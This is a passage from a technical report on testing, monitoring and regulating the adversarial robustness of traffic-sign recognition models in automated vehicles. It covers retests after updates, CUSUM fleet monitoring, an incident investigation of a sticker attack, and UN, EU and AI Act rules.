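Testers often keep the altered images from an earlier evasion test. Running them on the new version of the model is quick, but the result can make the model look much more robust than it is. The tester chose each alteration because it worked against the old weights, and the new weights may have different weaknesses.

Suppose 590 of 1,000 stored attack images fooled the old version, an adversarial accuracy of 41%. If only 200 of those 1,000 images fool the new version, its adversarial accuracy appears to be 80%. But a fresh search against the new weights might fool it on 610 images. Its true adversarial accuracy would then be at most 39%, and the update would not have helped.

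In the notation for evasion attacks, let δ_old be the stored change and θ_new the new weights. As long as δ_old is still one of the permitted changes S,

max over δ in S of ℓ( f(x + δ; θ_new), y ) ≥ ℓ( f(x + δ_old; θ_new), y )

Stored images that fool the new version prove a weakness, but if they fail to fool it, this proves very little, because another permitted change may be more harmful. Since a search can get stuck, the tester should start some searches from the stored change and others from random points, and keep the most harmful result, so that the new version cannot look stronger than it did with the stored images.

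Angioni and colleagues searched for attacks separately against each version of the model. They counted an image as newly vulnerable if the search found no successful attack on the old version but found one on the new version. In one of their updates, the share of 2,000 images misread under attack fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, a net drop of 18 images. The update protected 144 images that had been vulnerable, but made 126 others newly vulnerable.

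Counting the images whose results change between versions is a fair comparison only if the tester searches equally hard for attacks against both. If the tester restarts the search five times against the old version and 50 times against the new one, the new version will probably look weaker for that reason alone. Searching twice against the old version, from different starting points, shows how many results change by chance.

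### Robustness after fine-tuning and compression

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, usually for a short time. It can greatly improve ordinary accuracy while removing most of the resistance to attack. Angioni and colleagues took image classifiers that others had trained to resist attacks and fine-tuned them with focal distillation, using only unaltered images. The largest effect in their ten updates was:

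| Share of test images | Replacement before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Misread without an attack | 12.89% | 5.35% |
| Newly misread without an attack | 3.27% | 1.12% |
| Misread under attack | 40.65% | 84.05% |
| Newly vulnerable to attack | 5.25% | 40.35% |

A team that tested only ordinary images would have seen a more accurate model with fewer new errors, and might well have released it. The share of images misread under attack rose in all ten updates, by about 4 to 43 percentage points. Because the rise varied so much, a manufacturer cannot skip the test and estimate the new adversarial accuracy by subtracting a standard amount from the old one.

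The researchers then included attacked images in the fine-tuning and penalised the model for losing resistance the old version had. On average, this still improved ordinary accuracy by 1.62 points, while the share of images misread under attack rose by only 0.29 points. The share of newly vulnerable images was 0.18 points lower than after simply installing the replacement, or about four images in 2,000. So the method mainly prevented damage from fine-tuning and did little about weaknesses the replacement already had.

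As in the experiment by Dai and colleagues, the test used small, digitally altered CIFAR-10 images, so the percentages would be different for stickers on signs.

Compression changes the model without any further training. To save memory and time, engineers often store each weight as one of 256 values instead of a 32-bit number. With a spacing of 0.01 between values, a weight of 0.1274 becomes 0.13. Each rounding error is tiny, but a network has millions of them, and together they can change the answer for an image on which "stop" scored only slightly higher than another sign.

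Attack tests can also make a compressed model look more robust than it is. Rounding turns a smooth function into small steps with a gradient of zero, which can cause a gradient-based search to miss successful attacks, just as obfuscated gradients do. Testers should therefore compute attacks on the uncompressed model and try them on the compressed one, and also run a search that uses only the model's outputs. They should also repeat the backdoor scan, because a malicious supplier could tune the weights so that a backdoor becomes active only after rounding.

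### How a fixed test set wears out

A fixed test set allows a fair comparison between versions, but it becomes less useful each time developers act on the results. As with the 3,000 trials, the best score among many candidates may be due to luck. If 50 candidates with a true error rate of 1% made independent errors on the same 10,000 signs, the best one would misread about 78 on average, rather than 100. Real candidates share many errors, so the effect is usually smaller.

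Developers can also adapt a model to the test set without copying any images from it. If they see the model fail on three rusty stop signs, they may collect hundreds of photographs of rusty stop signs. This makes the car safer, but the score on those three signs no longer indicates how well the model handles kinds of damage that nobody thought to photograph.

The remedy is to use the fixed set together with fresh images, and to run both versions on both sets. Suppose each set contains 10,000 images:

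| | Errors of old version | Errors of new version |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | 100 | 80 |
| Fresh set | 130 | 130 |

Both versions make more errors on the fresh images than on the fixed set, so the fresh images are harder. But the new version outperforms the old one only on the fixed set, so the developers have probably adapted the model to that set. If they hadn't tested the old version on the fresh images, they might have attributed the new version's extra errors there to harder images alone.

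After a release, the fresh images can go into the training or development data, and the testers collect new ones for the next release. A separate team can keep the fixed set and report only the score for each condition. This keeps the set useful for longer but makes failures harder to repair. A good compromise is to show developers the images that failed, replace those images in the fixed set, and keep the rest hidden. Severe cases that once caused a failure should stay in a separate set that every version must pass.

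### Deciding on a release

The manufacturer should write down its limits before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a team under pressure to meet a deadline can easily find reasons why 98.7% is as good as 99%. For the sign recogniser, the limits might be:

- no more than one newly missed stop sign that a person can read easily
- no more than 110 errors in 10,000 signs overall
- no fall of more than three percentage points in adversarial accuracy at any tested distance

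The version with 15 newly missed stop signs would meet the limit on overall errors but fail the one on stop signs. Allowing no new errors would be impractical, since even two training runs on the same data produce models that make different errors. Each limit also has to suit the size of the test, because with only 100 attacked images per distance, a fall of three points could easily be due to chance.

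Holding back an update can be dangerous too if it repairs a weakness that attackers already know. The manufacturer could then release the repair only for a limited function, such as dashboard symbols, or separate it from the rest of the update. If the manufacturer makes an exception to its own limits, someone outside the development team should approve the exception and record the reasons.

Before the new version controls anything, it can run in the background in some cars while the old version drives, which engineers call shadow mode. People need to label only the images on which the versions disagree, because they disagree on every newly introduced error. In the 10,000-sign example, that is between 120 and 160 images. However, shadow mode cannot show how the car would have behaved after a different decision.

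In a staged release, the manufacturer installs the update in a small group of cars, waits, and gradually adds more. Suppose a new fault affects one stop-sign approach in 100,000, and 1,000 cars each make ten approaches a day. It would take about 300,000 approaches, or 30 days, to have a 95% chance of the fault occurring at least once, and someone would still have to notice it. If all 1,000 cars are in sunny places, a month without trouble is little evidence of how the update performs in snow. A staged release also provides little evidence about attacks, because an attacker may have no interest in the update until most cars have it.

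The manufacturer also needs a way to roll back to the old version. It should test the rollback in advance, because the old weights may not work properly with a new tracker or new camera settings. A rollback can also bring back a weakness that the update had fixed, so cars should accept an older version only with a fresh signature from the manufacturer. Otherwise, an attacker could reinstall a vulnerable version.

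The release record should contain both versions' hashes, the list of changes, the expired and repeated tests, the limits, the results and the name of the person who approved the release. For a staged release, it should also show which cars received which version and when. An investigator can then find out which weights a car was using on the day of a crash.

### What UN Regulation 156 requires

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), the companion to Regulation 155, covers software updates. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its update management system, and approval for each vehicle type that permits updates. In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, names ISO 24089 as the closest standard.

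The manufacturer must be able to identify every software version and the data, such as hashes, used to detect changes to it. It must also be able to identify which other systems depend on an updated one. For each update, it records the purpose, the systems affected, any effect on approved systems and whether it sought approval. It also confirms that the update is safe and secure and has passed verification and validation. The regulation does not specify what accuracy a learned component must reach or which attacks to test it against.

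Changes to a model's weights fall under *UN Regulation No. 156*. Glama's copy of the regulation defines software to include "digital data" as well as instructions, and weights are digital data. Its definition of an update applies whether the update arrives by radio or by cable.

Changing a model's weights does not automatically require a new check by the approval authority. The manufacturer first assesses whether the approval documents need new entries, whether old test results no longer cover the vehicle, and whether changed functions affect its approval. It may well find that none of these applies to a recogniser that only shows symbols and played no part in any approval test. But if the recogniser can make an automated car brake, the manufacturer needs a good reason to claim that the old test results still apply.

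That is harder to show for a learned component than for ordinary code. With ordinary code, an engineer can often point to the changed lines and show that the tested function does not use them. Retraining usually changes most of the weights at once, so the manufacturer has to compare how the two versions behave instead. An authority could reasonably ask for the errors that retraining introduced and the results of new attack tests, though neither appears in the regulation.

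The regulation also requires precautions during installation. According to UL's *Software update management systems according UNECE R156*, a guide from a certification company, the manufacturer must be able to restore the previous state if an update fails or is interrupted. This requirement doesn't cover a model that installs correctly and then misses stop signs, so the manufacturer needs a separate rollback plan for that case.

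UN working groups are still revising the rules on the identification numbers that Regulation 156 uses for the software relevant to each approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* summarises one interpretation of the newer amendments: updates to registered vehicles require such a number for every approval assessed during the update, unless the manufacturer plans no updates for that system. A separate proposal from May 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would let manufacturers apply for new approvals that distinguish the software in registered vehicles from the software in new ones. Two cars of the same type could then have different model weights under different approvals, and the manufacturer would have to keep assessment results for both.

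## Monitoring vehicles in service and responding to incidents

Once a release is in use, its behaviour on the road can reveal weaknesses that the tests missed. Serious crashes are too rare to reveal them quickly, so the manufacturer has to watch for more frequent events. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's approval rules for certain driverless vehicles, gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles that each drive one hour a day operates for 3.65 million hours a year, so at that limit it would have about one death every 2.7 years. If an update tripled the risk, there would still be only about one death a year, and the manufacturer might need several years to be sure that anything had changed.

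### Signals from one car and from many

| Signal | Example | Cause other than an attack | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between sensors, or with the map | The map contains a stop sign but the camera reports none | Outdated map; a lorry in front of the sign | Attacks on functions with no second source |
| Unfamiliar input | An image scores as very unlike the training images | Snow; a new kind of vehicle | A sticker that makes the model confidently wrong |
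| Sudden manoeuvre | The car brakes hard although the radar shows nothing ahead | A plastic bag on the road | A car that calmly drives past a hidden stop sign |
| Human intervention | The driver brakes, or a remote operator stops the car | A cautious driver | Errors that nobody notices in time |
| Output frequency | The share of "speed limit 30" outputs doubles in one city | The city has lowered its limits | An attack on one sign among thousands |

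A car can check the first three signals itself within a fraction of a second. Output frequencies are informative only when combined across many cars, because one car passes too few signs.

Interventions are hard to compare between systems because the people who make them have different roles. With driver assistance, the driver intervenes and is supposed to be watching the road. A driverless vehicle may have only a remote operator, who under the EU rules can confirm a manoeuvre or request a stop but does not drive. Fewer interventions could mean that the software has improved or that its supervisors have become less attentive.

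All these counts need a denominator. Fifty missed stop signs in a week could be a high or low error rate, depending on how many stop signs the cars passed, so the cars should also count the approaches where nothing went wrong.

### Detecting a shift with a cumulative sum

A single day's count varies too much to reveal a small decline. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a quality-control method that adds up small deviations over several days. Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 approaches a day to stop signs that are on its map. The cameras normally miss 1,000 of these signs, with a standard deviation of 50 from day to day. If xₜ is the number missed on day t, the monitoring software calculates

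Sₜ = max( 0, Sₜ₋₁ + (xₜ − 1,000)/50 − k )

The sum starts at S₀ = 0 and triggers an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a limit h. Common choices are k = 0.5 and h = 5. Subtracting k moves the sum back towards zero on ordinary days. Taking the maximum prevents a run of good days from offsetting a later decline and hiding it.

Suppose the cameras miss 1,110, 1,090, 1,120 and 1,100 signs on the four days after an update. The sum rises to 1.7, 3.0, 4.9 and 6.4, so the alarm comes on the fourth day. The average reaction time depends on the size of the change:

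| Extra missed signs per day | Average time until an alarm |
|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | About 940 days |
| 25 | 38 days |
| 50 | 10 days |
| 100 | 4 days |

Lowering the threshold h to 4 would cut the detection time from ten days to about eight, but false alarms would be almost three times as frequent. A manufacturer also needs many such sums to cover different regions and outputs. With 200 sums, it would get a false alarm roughly every five days even at h = 5.

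These figures assume that the days are independent and that the normal level stays the same. In practice, the first week of snow would probably set off the alarm, so analysts should compare snowy days with earlier snowy days. They should also keep using the normal level from the last full assessment, so that a slow decline does not change what counts as normal.

An alarm based on a fleet-wide total is slow to detect an attack in one place. If a sticker hides one stop sign from all 30 fleet cars that pass it each day, the daily total rises by about 30, and the alarm takes almost four weeks on average to go off. Someone who looked at that junction alone would notice the problem on the first day, because there would be 30 misses instead of the usual none or one.

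### 10,800 false alarms for each attack

The alternative is to raise an alarm for each suspicious decision, but then even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. If 10,000 vehicles drive one hour a day and make ten decisions a second, they make 360 million decisions a day. At one false alarm per million decisions, the detector raises 360 false alarms a day, or 10,800 in 30 days. If there is one real attack a month, the chance that a given alarm is real is below 0.01%.

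Checking 360 alarms a day at five minutes each takes 30 hours of work. Robotaxis would produce more alarms because they drive for longer. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached a combined 8,000 vehicles in 2025. If each drove ten hours a day, the same detector would raise 2,880 false alarms daily.

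The manufacturer could set a stricter threshold that produces one false alarm per billion decisions, or only about 11 a month, but the detector would then miss attacks that look only slightly unusual.

Each car has a false alarm only about once every 28 days, so the car can respond to an alarm even if no person checks it, for instance by slowing down a little.

### Grouping alarms by place and time

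A sticker on a sign affects many passing cars, while most random false alarms occur in different places. Suppose the 360 daily false alarms fall randomly on 50,000 junctions and road sections. Each place then has an average of λ = 360/50,000 = 0.0072 false alarms a day. The chance that it has at least m of them is roughly λᵐ/m!, which gives:

| What an analyst looks at | False cases |
|---|---|
| Every alarm | 360 a day |
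| Places with at least two alarms in a day | About 1.3 a day |
| Places with at least three alarms in a day | About one in 320 days |

The alarms in a group should come from different cars, or one dirty camera could produce a group by itself.

In practice, false alarms also cluster. Low sun may affect every car that turns west at the same junction on the same evening, so there will be more false groups than the table suggests. Comparing a place with its record from previous days removes some of these groups. The rest are often still worth investigating, because a junction where the sun regularly blinds cameras is dangerous even without an attacker.

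Grouping alarms by time can reveal attacks that don't depend on a place, such as a false update. With 360 false alarms spread over the day, one arrives every four minutes on average, so ten in one minute would almost certainly have a common cause. The cause might still be harmless, such as a brief failure of satellite positioning.

Both kinds of grouping delay detection and miss some attacks. If the rule requires alarms from three cars, two may have run the stop sign before anyone looks. On a quiet road, three fleet cars may never pass the sticker in one day, and an attack on one person's car produces no group. An attacker who knows the rule could also move the sticker after every second car. The manufacturer should therefore store single alarms so that analysts can search them later, and a person should always examine severe single events such as collisions.

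### One suspected attack from alarm to closure

Suppose three cars with an ADS pass the same junction on the same day, and none detects the stop sign shown on the map. The third has to brake hard for a cyclist, but nobody is hurt. The monitoring software groups the three alarms and sends them to an analyst.

The analyst first has the cars keep recordings they would otherwise overwrite. She copies the images, the model's outputs and the software versions, computes hashes of the copies and notes who has access to them. Someone also has to reach the sign before rain, a cleaning crew or the attacker changes it, because a marking may cover only a few pixels in the cars' images. The road authority takes down the sign and keeps it.

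The manufacturer should protect other road users even before it can explain the alarm. It can set its cars to stop at this junction whatever the camera detects. If similar alarms come from other junctions, it may have to switch the function off wherever only the camera can detect a stop sign. It should keep the restriction as narrow as the evidence allows, because otherwise someone could use a few cheap stickers to shut down a whole service.

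Engineers then try to reproduce the event by running the stored images through the exact model that was in the cars. If the model detects the sign, they look for images that reached the model late, a hardware fault, or a difference between the laboratory's version and the compressed one in the car. In this case, the model misses the sign again. The images show a small patterned sticker near the rim, and when the engineers digitally paint over it, the model detects the sign in every frame. They confirm this with the real sign on a test track, because the digital edit might also have removed a reflection.

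This shows that the sticker caused the error but not that anyone designed it to do so. A dirty lens is an unlikely explanation, because three cars failed at one sign and worked elsewhere. The engineers put 50 ordinary stickers of the same size in the same position to find out whether any sticker would have the same effect. If the original hides the sign in 80% of frames and the others almost never do, somebody probably designed it. If even a crude copy of the pattern produces the same wrong answer on many kinds of sign, the model may contain a backdoor, and the investigation has to include the supplier's training data.

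The evidence has to be strong because attacks are rare. Suppose one in 100 such groups of alarms comes from an attack, and the sticker comparison is positive for 90% of attacks and 2% of other cases. A positive result then raises the probability of an attack from 1% to about 31%. A second positive result, from an equally accurate and independent test, would raise it to about 95%. The manufacturer can repair the weakness even if investigators never find out who put up the sticker or why.

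Replacing the sign ends the danger at this junction, but every car still has the weakness. The manufacturer could retrain the model and make cars slow down whenever the map and camera data conflict about a stop sign. It tests the repaired version like any other update. It also needs to update the attack's rating in the TARA, since the attack has now worked on a public road.

The manufacturer then informs the approval authority and the supplier, which may have sold the same model to other carmakers. The first notice can describe the affected versions and a temporary protection but leave out the pattern, because anyone could print it. Other carmakers need the pattern to test their own vehicles, so they should get it in confidence as soon as possible.

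The manufacturer can close the case when most cars have the repair, it has lifted the restriction, and a set period of monitoring has produced no similar alarms. Some cases will never be explained. The manufacturer should close those too, but record what it tested and keep the evidence in case something similar happens.

### Logs, storage and privacy

An investigation like this needs:

- camera images and other sensor data from shortly before and after the event
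- the model's outputs and scores, and what the tracker and planner did with them
- the hash of the weights and the versions of the software and map
- the time, position, speed and weather
- all interventions and alarms
- the update history of the car and the access logs of the update server

The EU regulation requires much less. A driverless vehicle must record 17 kinds of occurrence, including collisions, emergency manoeuvres, failures and requests to a remote operator. For each, it stores the reason where appropriate, the date, the position, the time to within one second and the software version, which is particularly useful for finding out whether an update caused a problem. The required data do not include images or the outputs of individual models. If a car drives past a hidden stop sign and none of the 17 occurrences follows, the required log would contain no record of the error.

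Conventional crash recorders help even less. TRL's *Preparing for UN ADS regulation* explains that they typically record only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags, so they miss less severe incidents such as collisions with pedestrians. The UN regulation on these recorders, available from EUR-Lex, covers what they must store and how the data survive a crash, but leaves the tools for reading the data to national or regional rules.

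Storing every camera image is impractical. If a camera produces ten images a second of half a megabyte each, one hour of driving produces 18 gigabytes, and 10,000 cars each driven for an hour a day would send 180 terabytes a day from one camera each. Cars can instead keep the last 30 seconds in memory and save them, along with the next 30 seconds, only after an alarm. At 360 alarms a day across the fleet, this would produce 108 gigabytes a day. However, an attack that raises no alarm would leave no images. Saving a small random sample of ordinary approaches to signs would give investigators some chance of finding such an attack.

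The European Commission also allows vehicles to overwrite their oldest data first when the memory is full. It recommends space for 2,500 timestamps, to correspond to six months of use, or about 14 a day. A busy robotaxi that recorded 50 a day would fill the memory in 50 days.

Privacy law also limits these logs, because positions and times reveal where people live and work, and images show faces and number plates. EU data protection law generally allows a manufacturer to keep personal data only for a specific purpose and only as long as that purpose requires. The EU regulation also requires that ADS data read out together with the crash recorder omit the date, the time and anything else that identifies the vehicle, its user or its owner. These data may give times only relative to the crash. Investigators therefore cannot use them to match the crash with alarms from other cars, although the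 vehicle's separate ADS log does contain the date and position.

A manufacturer can protect privacy and still investigate incidents. To group alarms, it needs the location and the number of different cars but not the owners' names, so each car can send a random identifier that changes daily. Once analysts have ruled out a clip, the manufacturer can delete it after a few weeks. Blurring faces changes the pixels, so the model may no longer repeat its error on the blurred clip. The manufacturer can therefore keep an encrypted original for a short time and give only investigators access to it.

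Authorities and manufacturers may also want to use the same log for different purposes. An expert group at UNECE decided that the main purpose of data storage for automated driving is to monitor safety and to establish when the ADS was in control, although others may use the data to settle who is liable.

### Service duties under EU Regulation 2022/1426

The EU regulation applies to fully automated vehicles used for transport within a predefined area, for transport on a fixed route between two points, or for automated valet parking. It does not cover driver assistance systems.

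A manufacturer needs a certificate for its safety management system, the processes it uses to keep the automated driving system (ADS) safe from development to decommissioning. The certificate is valid for at most three years. The processes must include collecting data on incidents caused by the ADS, dealing with safety gaps found after registration, and updating vehicles if necessary. The manufacturer must also look out for worn sensors and new traffic situations, and arrange regular independent internal audits, for example every two years.

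Suppliers must meet some of the same requirements, but not those on collecting incident data and closing gaps after registration. The supplier of a sign recogniser may therefore learn of its failures only if the carmaker reports them, which is another reason to cover such reporting in the contract.

The 2022 text also sets deadlines for reports:

| What the manufacturer reports | When | To whom |
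|---|---|---|
| Critical occurrences | Without delay | Approval and market surveillance authorities and the Commission |
| Listed short-term occurrences that it has to remedy | Within one month | The same |
| All listed occurrences, with evidence of how safely the ADS performs | Every year | The authority that approved the vehicle |

A critical occurrence is a collision with the ADS engaged that leads to an injury requiring medical assistance, damage above a threshold or an airbag deployment. Non-critical occurrences include emergency manoeuvres that prevent a collision and any circumstance that may have influenced the safety of the ADS. The near miss with the cyclist would be non-critical. If it falls under the listed short-term occurrences, the manufacturer has one month to report it. That is a long time, because anyone can copy the sticker in the meantime.

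The European Commission has since amended the regulation through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The change took effect on 24 March 2026 and removed the limit on how many vehicles with automated valet parking a manufacturer can get approved, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment of Automated Valet* (2026). Manufacturers should check the deadlines against the amended version.

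### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems. It voted twice on the same requirements, once for each of two international agreements with different members. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, Canada and China, does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals. The rules do not cover driver assistance systems.

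Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system for the whole life of the automated driving system (ADS), according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They must also continuously monitor and report how the vehicles perform, and install a system that stores safety-relevant data. A co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said the rules rely more on safety management, monitoring and the safety case (the manufacturer's documented argument that the vehicle is safe) than on strict tests with pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The law firm Sidley found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft of the global version (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Authorities will therefore have to judge whether a manufacturer's monitoring is good enough.

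Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News (2026) expected this in about a month, while the secretary of the responsible working party told the news agency AFP that it would be January 2027. A formal United Nations notice (2026) supports the later date for the 1958 agreement. The Secretary-General issued the notice on 30 July 2026, giving member countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the rules become UN Regulation No. 185 and enter into force on the day of adoption, around 30 January 2027. The regulation was therefore still legally a draft in early October 2026. UN News may have confused its entry into force with the notice, which came five weeks after the vote.

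The version under the 1998 agreement is called Global Technical Regulation No. 26. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a favourable vote formally establishes such a regulation. Each country is then expected to start incorporating all or part of it into national law, and must explain in writing if it decides it can't. The June vote alone therefore does not oblige any manufacturer in the United States to monitor its cars.

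The details may still change. A UNECE list of future work from May 2026 included data storage and the practical side of monitoring, and the drafting group has asked permission to prepare amendments to both regulations. The forum also changed the data-recording specifications shortly before the vote (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), so descriptions of earlier drafts are not entirely reliable on this point.

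### Do these duties cover deliberate attacks?

The EU reporting duties apply to dangerous events whatever their cause. If a sticker on a road sign makes a driverless vehicle crash, the manufacturer has to report the crash even if it thinks the sign was merely worn. But the duties do not require it to investigate whether someone caused the error on purpose, so it could report a series of attacks as ordinary recognition errors and still meet every deadline.

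The EU regulation relies mainly on UN Regulation 155 to address attacks. It requires protection of the ADS from "unauthorised access", which a sticker on a road sign does not involve. The manufacturer's safety analysis must also cover "intentional tampering of the ADS" and cybersecurity threats, the latter through the analysis under Regulation 155. Replacing the model's weights would count as tampering, but the term is a poor fit for changing a road sign. The EU regulation therefore covers evasion attacks only as far as Regulation 155 does, and that extent is open to dispute. The manufacturer must also ensure effective communication between its safety and cybersecurity departments, and could use this to have a security specialist review every unexplained recognition error.

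The duty to record data helps more with attacks on the car's computers than with attacks on what its cameras see, such as an altered road sign. Stored data must be protected against manipulation, so an intruder should find it hard to erase the traces, but the log would not contain a picture of the altered sign.

Whether the UN rules cover attacks on learned components is less certain. The published summaries describe duties on monitoring, safety management and data storage but do not mention such attacks. Like the EU regulation, the draft that Sidley describes protects stored data from unauthorised access and manipulation. It also provides that the ADS's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision", and an authority could reasonably apply this to a collision caused by a sticker. That would make the manufacturer responsible for the collision without requiring it to look for attacks or keep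 the images needed to recognise them.

In countries that apply Regulation 155, its duty to monitor for new threats will apply alongside the new rules. The United States, Canada and China do not belong to the 1958 agreement under which it was issued. If they adopt the global version, any duty to look for attacks on vehicles in service will have to come from their own rules.

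## Where current practice falls short

China has its own mandatory vehicle cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, and does not apply UN Regulation 155. The table compares the Chinese standard with the main UN, EU and ISO documents. The last row is Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which does not apply directly to cars. "Unconfirmed" means the answer would need checking against the full text.

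| Document | Names learned components? | Requires attack tests? | Sets a pass mark for a model? | Requires repetition after a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | No | Tests of protective measures, none specific to models | No | Risk assessment must stay current; no set retest |
| UN Regulation 156 | No, but its definition of software covers weights | No | No | Verification of each update; no set tests |
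| ISO/SAE 21434 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No, only risk values | Unconfirmed |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes | Recommends robustness tests; scope does not mention attackers | No, the manufacturer sets its own | Unconfirmed |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Unconfirmed | Relies mainly on Regulation 155 | No, only an indicative limit on deaths for the whole vehicle | Unconfirmed |
| UN automated driving rules of 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None in the draft of the global version | Unconfirmed |
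| GB 44495-2024 | Unconfirmed | Yes, for connections, communications, updates and data | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes | Measures against attacks; no set tests | No | Consistent performance throughout life; no set retest |

Only two of these documents clearly mention machine-learning components. One is a voluntary specification and the other is a law that does not bind carmakers directly. BSI (2023) had already noted at a conference that important automotive regulations were "largely w/o AI-specific features".

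The Chinese standard has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Like Regulation 155, it requires a cybersecurity management system, but it also prescribes technical tests, such as testing whether a vehicle checks that an update is genuine. This last test helps protect against an intruder replacing a model's weights, but not against someone putting a sticker on a stop sign to mislead the model.

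It is much easier to write a test for a fake update than for a sticker meant to make a model miss road signs. The vehicle passes the update test if it rejects the update and fails if it installs it. An evasion test like the sticker test produces a rate, such as 12 missed signs in 100 approaches, and somebody has to decide whether that rate is acceptable.

### How the AI Act reaches cars

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies its main technical requirements to high-risk systems, including AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Manufacturers of medical devices, for example, have to meet these requirements as well as the rules for medical devices. Cars are on a separate list. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, the only parts of the Act that apply to products on that list are the rule for classifying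 them, a new article on real-world tests, and some final provisions that mostly change other laws.

Two of those final provisions matter for cars. The European Commission's *Article 107* and *Article 109* pages give their wording. When the Commission adopts further rules under two existing vehicle laws, and these rules concern AI systems that are safety components, the AI Act's technical requirements "shall be taken into account". For a sign recogniser, this would work as follows:

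1. The Commission drafts or amends rules on vehicle approval.
2. It considers the AI Act's requirements, including Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
3. If it includes a duty to test against attacks, manufacturers have to show the approval authority that they have done so.

A carmaker that runs no evasion test does not break the AI Act until the third step. The two provisions have applied only since 27 July 2026. The latest changes to the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles took effect in March 2026, so the Commission did not yet have to consider Article 15 when it made them.

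"Taken into account" is also a weak duty, because the Commission could consider attack tests and still decide that existing cybersecurity rules are enough. According to the preamble to the 2026 amendments, vehicle laws are expected to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course", but a preamble creates no obligation and this one gives no date.

### What Article 15 would add

*Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. Where appropriate, the system must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples.

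Manufacturers can argue that a sticker on a road sign is not a cyber threat under Regulation 155 because it does not touch the car. Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which describes the sticker well. A similar duty in vehicle law would settle this dispute.

The article also requires developers of systems that continue to learn after sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This would hardly help against the "SHOP" sign from the 2021 study, because the harmful label in that example came from a human operator, not from the model's output. The provision on poisoned data fits the example better.

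Providers would have to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Buyers could then compare cars, but a manufacturer might give only the benign accuracy, since the article does not specify which measure is relevant. A figure of 99% on clear days would not measure accuracy in snow or under sticker attacks.

The article covers accidental errors and attacks in separate paragraphs, but researchers often call resistance to both "robustness". The 2025 paper *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that adversarial or non-adversarial factors can change a model's outputs, and that work on non-adversarial factors often deals with distribution shift. A carmaker should therefore not present good results in rain and fog as evidence that it complies with the paragraph on attacks.

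Article 15 does not specify a required accuracy, which attacks to test or how often to test. The Commission only has to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. A manufacturer that tested against a single attack from 2018 could claim an "appropriate" level of security, and an authority would need its own standard to dispute that claim.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

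The amendments postponed the requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. These requirements do not apply directly to cars, so carmakers will have no duty to meet Article 15 on that date unless vehicle law has changed by then.

The more precise definition of a safety component now covers a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers people or property. It excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, user assistance or automation. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), writing shortly before the final text, expected the change to narrow the range of vehicle functions that count as high-risk.

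The change is probably small for the functions that matter most. If a sign recogniser can make an automated car brake, its failure endangers people, so it is a safety component even if the manufacturer describes it as a convenience. A recogniser that only shows a symbol on the dashboard is more likely to fall outside the definition, but a software update that lets it set the car's speed could change its classification.

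EU countries may now also allow real-world tests of AI in vehicles to check whether it meets the Act's technical requirements. The developer and the responsible authority must agree on a test plan. A carmaker could use these real-world tests to try out attack tests before any law requires them, and authorities would gain experience. But participation is voluntary for both countries and manufacturers.

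The European Union treated machinery differently from cars and aircraft:

| | Cars | Civil aircraft | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Commission has to do with the technical requirements | Take them into account when it adopts further rules | The same | Adopt rules that reflect them |
| Do monitoring after sale and incident reports have to be included? | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline | None | None | 2 August 2028 |

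Aviation is no further ahead than road transport in setting AI requirements. The amendments filled gaps in the original Act by adding the aviation clause to seven more articles of the EU's aviation law, but aviation authorities keep their own procedures for certifying aircraft. Machinery is the better model for cars, because factory robots will have to meet specific AI requirements by a known date. There is no such date for automated cars that use similar image recognition on public roads.

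### What the UN groups have done since 2023

Much of the detail in vehicle rules comes from UN working groups. In May 2023, the co-chair of the group on cybersecurity and software updates explained that its proposed terms of reference did not mention AI because the group "did not identify AI-specific deliverables" (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for an update of Recommendations for Automotive Cyber Security and Software*, 2023). Its members may have seen attacks on learned components as a risk but expected Regulation 155's general duties to cover them, or another group to take up the subject.

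In 2026, the group has worked mostly on other matters, such as vehicles built in several stages, identifying software versions and which authority should issue certificates. Its draft terms to November 2029, as summarised by UNECE, again contain no task on AI. In September 2026, the parent working party adopted two draft changes to Regulation 155, on its scope and on certificates, for a vote in March 2027, but neither adds a test for learned components.

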